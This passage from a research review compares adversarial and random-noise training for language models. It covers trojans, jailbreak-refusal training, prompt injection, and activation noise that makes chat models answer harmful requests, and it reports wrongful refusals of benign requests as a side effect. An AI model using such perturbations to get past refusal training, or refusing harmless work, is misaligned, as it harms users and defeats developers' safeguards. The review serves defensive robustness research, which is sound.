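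Each method also strengthened some trojans in the language model, depending on the settings and the length of training. Perturbing a model while training it on clean data can therefore make a hidden fault worse.

The comparison supports searching for adversarial perturbations, but less firmly than the MNIST controls did. Casper and colleagues give percentages only when comparing latent with input training, so the size of the advantage over random noise is unclear. They chose which layer to perturb based on the results, and they concede that latent training is less predictable and needs more tuning. Picking the best trade-offs from many runs hides that unpredictability. They also gave the noise the same range of sizes as the attack, although in image experiments noise was a useful defence only when it was several times larger than the attack.

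### Noise for accuracy on ordinary text

If the goal is better performance on ordinary text, random noise can match the adversary. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, add noise z to the embeddings x and penalize any change in the model's answer:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+z)\big).$$

KL_S is a symmetric version of the KL measure in TRADES, and λ sets its weight. Of two earlier methods, SMART uses the same penalty but searches for the worst z, and FreeLB trains directly on worst-case perturbations. The table gives results for RoBERTa on two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. Compute is measured in forward passes.

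| Training | Compute per update | Grammar score | Review accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 68.0 | 96.4% |
| Ordinary, longer and better tuned | 3 | 69.4 | 96.9% |
| FreeLB | at least 6 | 71.1 | 96.7% |
| SMART | at least 6 | 70.6 | 96.9% |
| Random noise | 4 | 71.2 | 97.0% |

The noise and tuned ordinary rows show the best of ten runs, while the FreeLB and SMART figures come from earlier papers, so differences of a few tenths are not meaningful. But searching for a worst-case perturbation brought no visible benefit here, and it took at least 1.5 times as much compute as noise. The experiment included no attacks, so it doesn't contradict the advantage that Casper and colleagues found for latent adversarial training.

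### Model size and random tokens

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are more robust without adversarial training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models into classifiers, using 20,000 examples per task, and attacked them by adding a few tokens to the end of the text. The models in one family, Pythia, range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so model size varies while the data stay fixed, unlike in the image study by Zimmerli and colleagues.

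Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. In film review classification, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to identify the longer of two words, size made no difference. Results for a newer model family, Qwen2.5, were also mixed.

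Adversarial training helped much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new adversarial examples, then trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the clean data and all the adversarial examples so far. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. With more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

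Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become equally robust. But each round takes so much more compute in a larger model that the larger models needed more compute in total. At any given size, the attacker gained an advantage when both sides doubled their compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse if the trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested.

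Howe and colleagues also trained models on random tokens and attacked them with tokens chosen using gradients. The attack's success rate on the smallest models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models benefited less. They suspect that small models learn a simple rule about strange endings, and that this rule is not enough to help larger models further.

This control is stronger than pure noise because the program drew random tokens until the model made a mistake, up to a limit of 1,024 to 2,048 tries. It resembles the worst-of-ten method for weather, but with far more draws. It still gave much less protection than training on the gradient-based attack.

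Robustness also depended on where the attack placed the extra tokens. Models trained on attacks at the end of the text gained little protection against attacks at the beginning. When the tokens were 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, but small models did not on some tasks.

### Harmful requests and wrongful refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Xhonneux and colleagues use a targeted attack, which perturbs the embeddings to make a particular harmful answer more likely. They then train the model to refuse despite the perturbation and to avoid the harmful answer. Because a model could do this by refusing everything, they also train it on ordinary conversations.

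The main attraction of embedding training is lower compute. An earlier method, R2D2, searches for actual tokens that break the model, and its training took 299 times as many forward and backward passes as embedding training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that embedding training also protects against attacks with real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, proving for a simplified linear model that an upper limit on the error under text attacks falls as the embedding budget grows.

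R2D2 also made a model refuse many harmless requests, while models trained on embedding attacks refused far fewer. Earlier tests did not detect this problem with R2D2 because they measured usefulness without the usual chat format.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) includes an important control, refusal training on the same harmful requests without any perturbation. The full method adds targeted attacks on the embeddings and on four hidden layers. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B over three training runs, and the attack column averages five kinds of jailbreak.

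| Training | Attack success | Benign requests answered | Knowledge test | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 100% | 63.8% | – |
| Refusals only | 7.2% | 100% | 63.9% | 1 |
| Refusals with embedding and latent attacks | 2.2% | 99.8% | 61.3% | 9 |

Refusal training without perturbation produced about three quarters of the total improvement. Adding adversarial perturbations during training prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that still succeeded, but used nine times the compute and lowered the score on the knowledge test by 2.6 points.

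On an older model, Llama-2-7B, wrongful refusals rose from 2.4% to 6.4% with plain refusal training, to 5.6% when embedding attacks were added, and to 3.8% when latent attacks were added as well. The standard errors for the three trained models are between 1.6 and 3.5 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

None of the training methods in this comparison uses random perturbation, so we can't tell whether the last five points came from the adversarial search or whether any perturbation would have produced them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training with untargeted latent attacks worked about as well as training with targeted ones against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters, at least between these two kinds of search.

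Training with embedding attacks doesn't always make a model safer than training on fixed text, and it can make the model less useful. *SecPO* (October 2026) studies prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model has to process. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, either on fixed text examples or with embedding attacks on the same data. Injections succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on fixed text, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time in the six versions with embedding attacks. In one of those versions, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten lowered the success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on maths problems from 83.0% to 69.7%. These results cover only one model.

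Other recent work mostly refines the attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the hardest examples, and also describes MixAT, which combines embedding attacks with some real text attacks. The amount of data varies widely. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), earlier latent training for refusals used 150,000 to 200,000 benign examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones, whereas its own method uses 66 statements about personality traits. The examples also differ in content, so comparing these methods can't isolate the effect of the number of examples.

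### Training on random activation noise

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, train models to keep giving safe answers while random noise disturbs one hidden layer. They call the method "adversarial" patch training, although it involves no search. It rescales the noise to have the same mean μ and standard deviation s as the n activations it disturbs. The squared length of the noise is then

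$$\|\delta\|_2^2=n(\mu^2+s^2)=\|h\|_2^2,$$

where h is the list of activations. The noise is therefore as long as the activations themselves. Gu and colleagues describe such changes as minor, but relative to what they disturb, they are 10 to 20 times the budgets that Xhonneux and colleagues used for embeddings.

At that size, random noise can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, without any search. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, noise in the most vulnerable layer led to harmful answers for 41% of requests, compared with 82% for perturbations along the gradient. The figures for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were 45% and 74%.

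After only 20 training steps with noise, the average success rate of random perturbations on held-out cases fell from 29% to 9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 35% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on maths problems fell by four points for Qwen and three for Llama. But Gu and colleagues compare the trained models only with the originals. Training on the same safe answers without noise might account for some of the gain, as refusal training did for Sheshadri and colleagues. The main test also used the same kind of random noise as the training, so it doesn't show how well noise training protects against perturbations found by a search.

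*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) found that more ordinary data did not make a model more resistant to activation noise. The experiment trained Gemma 2B on maths problems, with 7,000 examples per pass, and varied how many of them were distinct. Accuracy under noise ended up in the same range each time, and more passes made no difference either. The comparison is well matched, but it covers a small amount of data and measures maths performance rather than refusals.

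With a small change to their method, Sheshadri and colleagues could run the missing noise control. They would draw δ at random for the same layers, with the same budgets, requests, answers and number of updates. A second run should use the noise size that works best instead of the attacker's budget, since larger noise worked better on pictures. If either run matched the 2.2% success rate, developers could get the same protection with much less compute.
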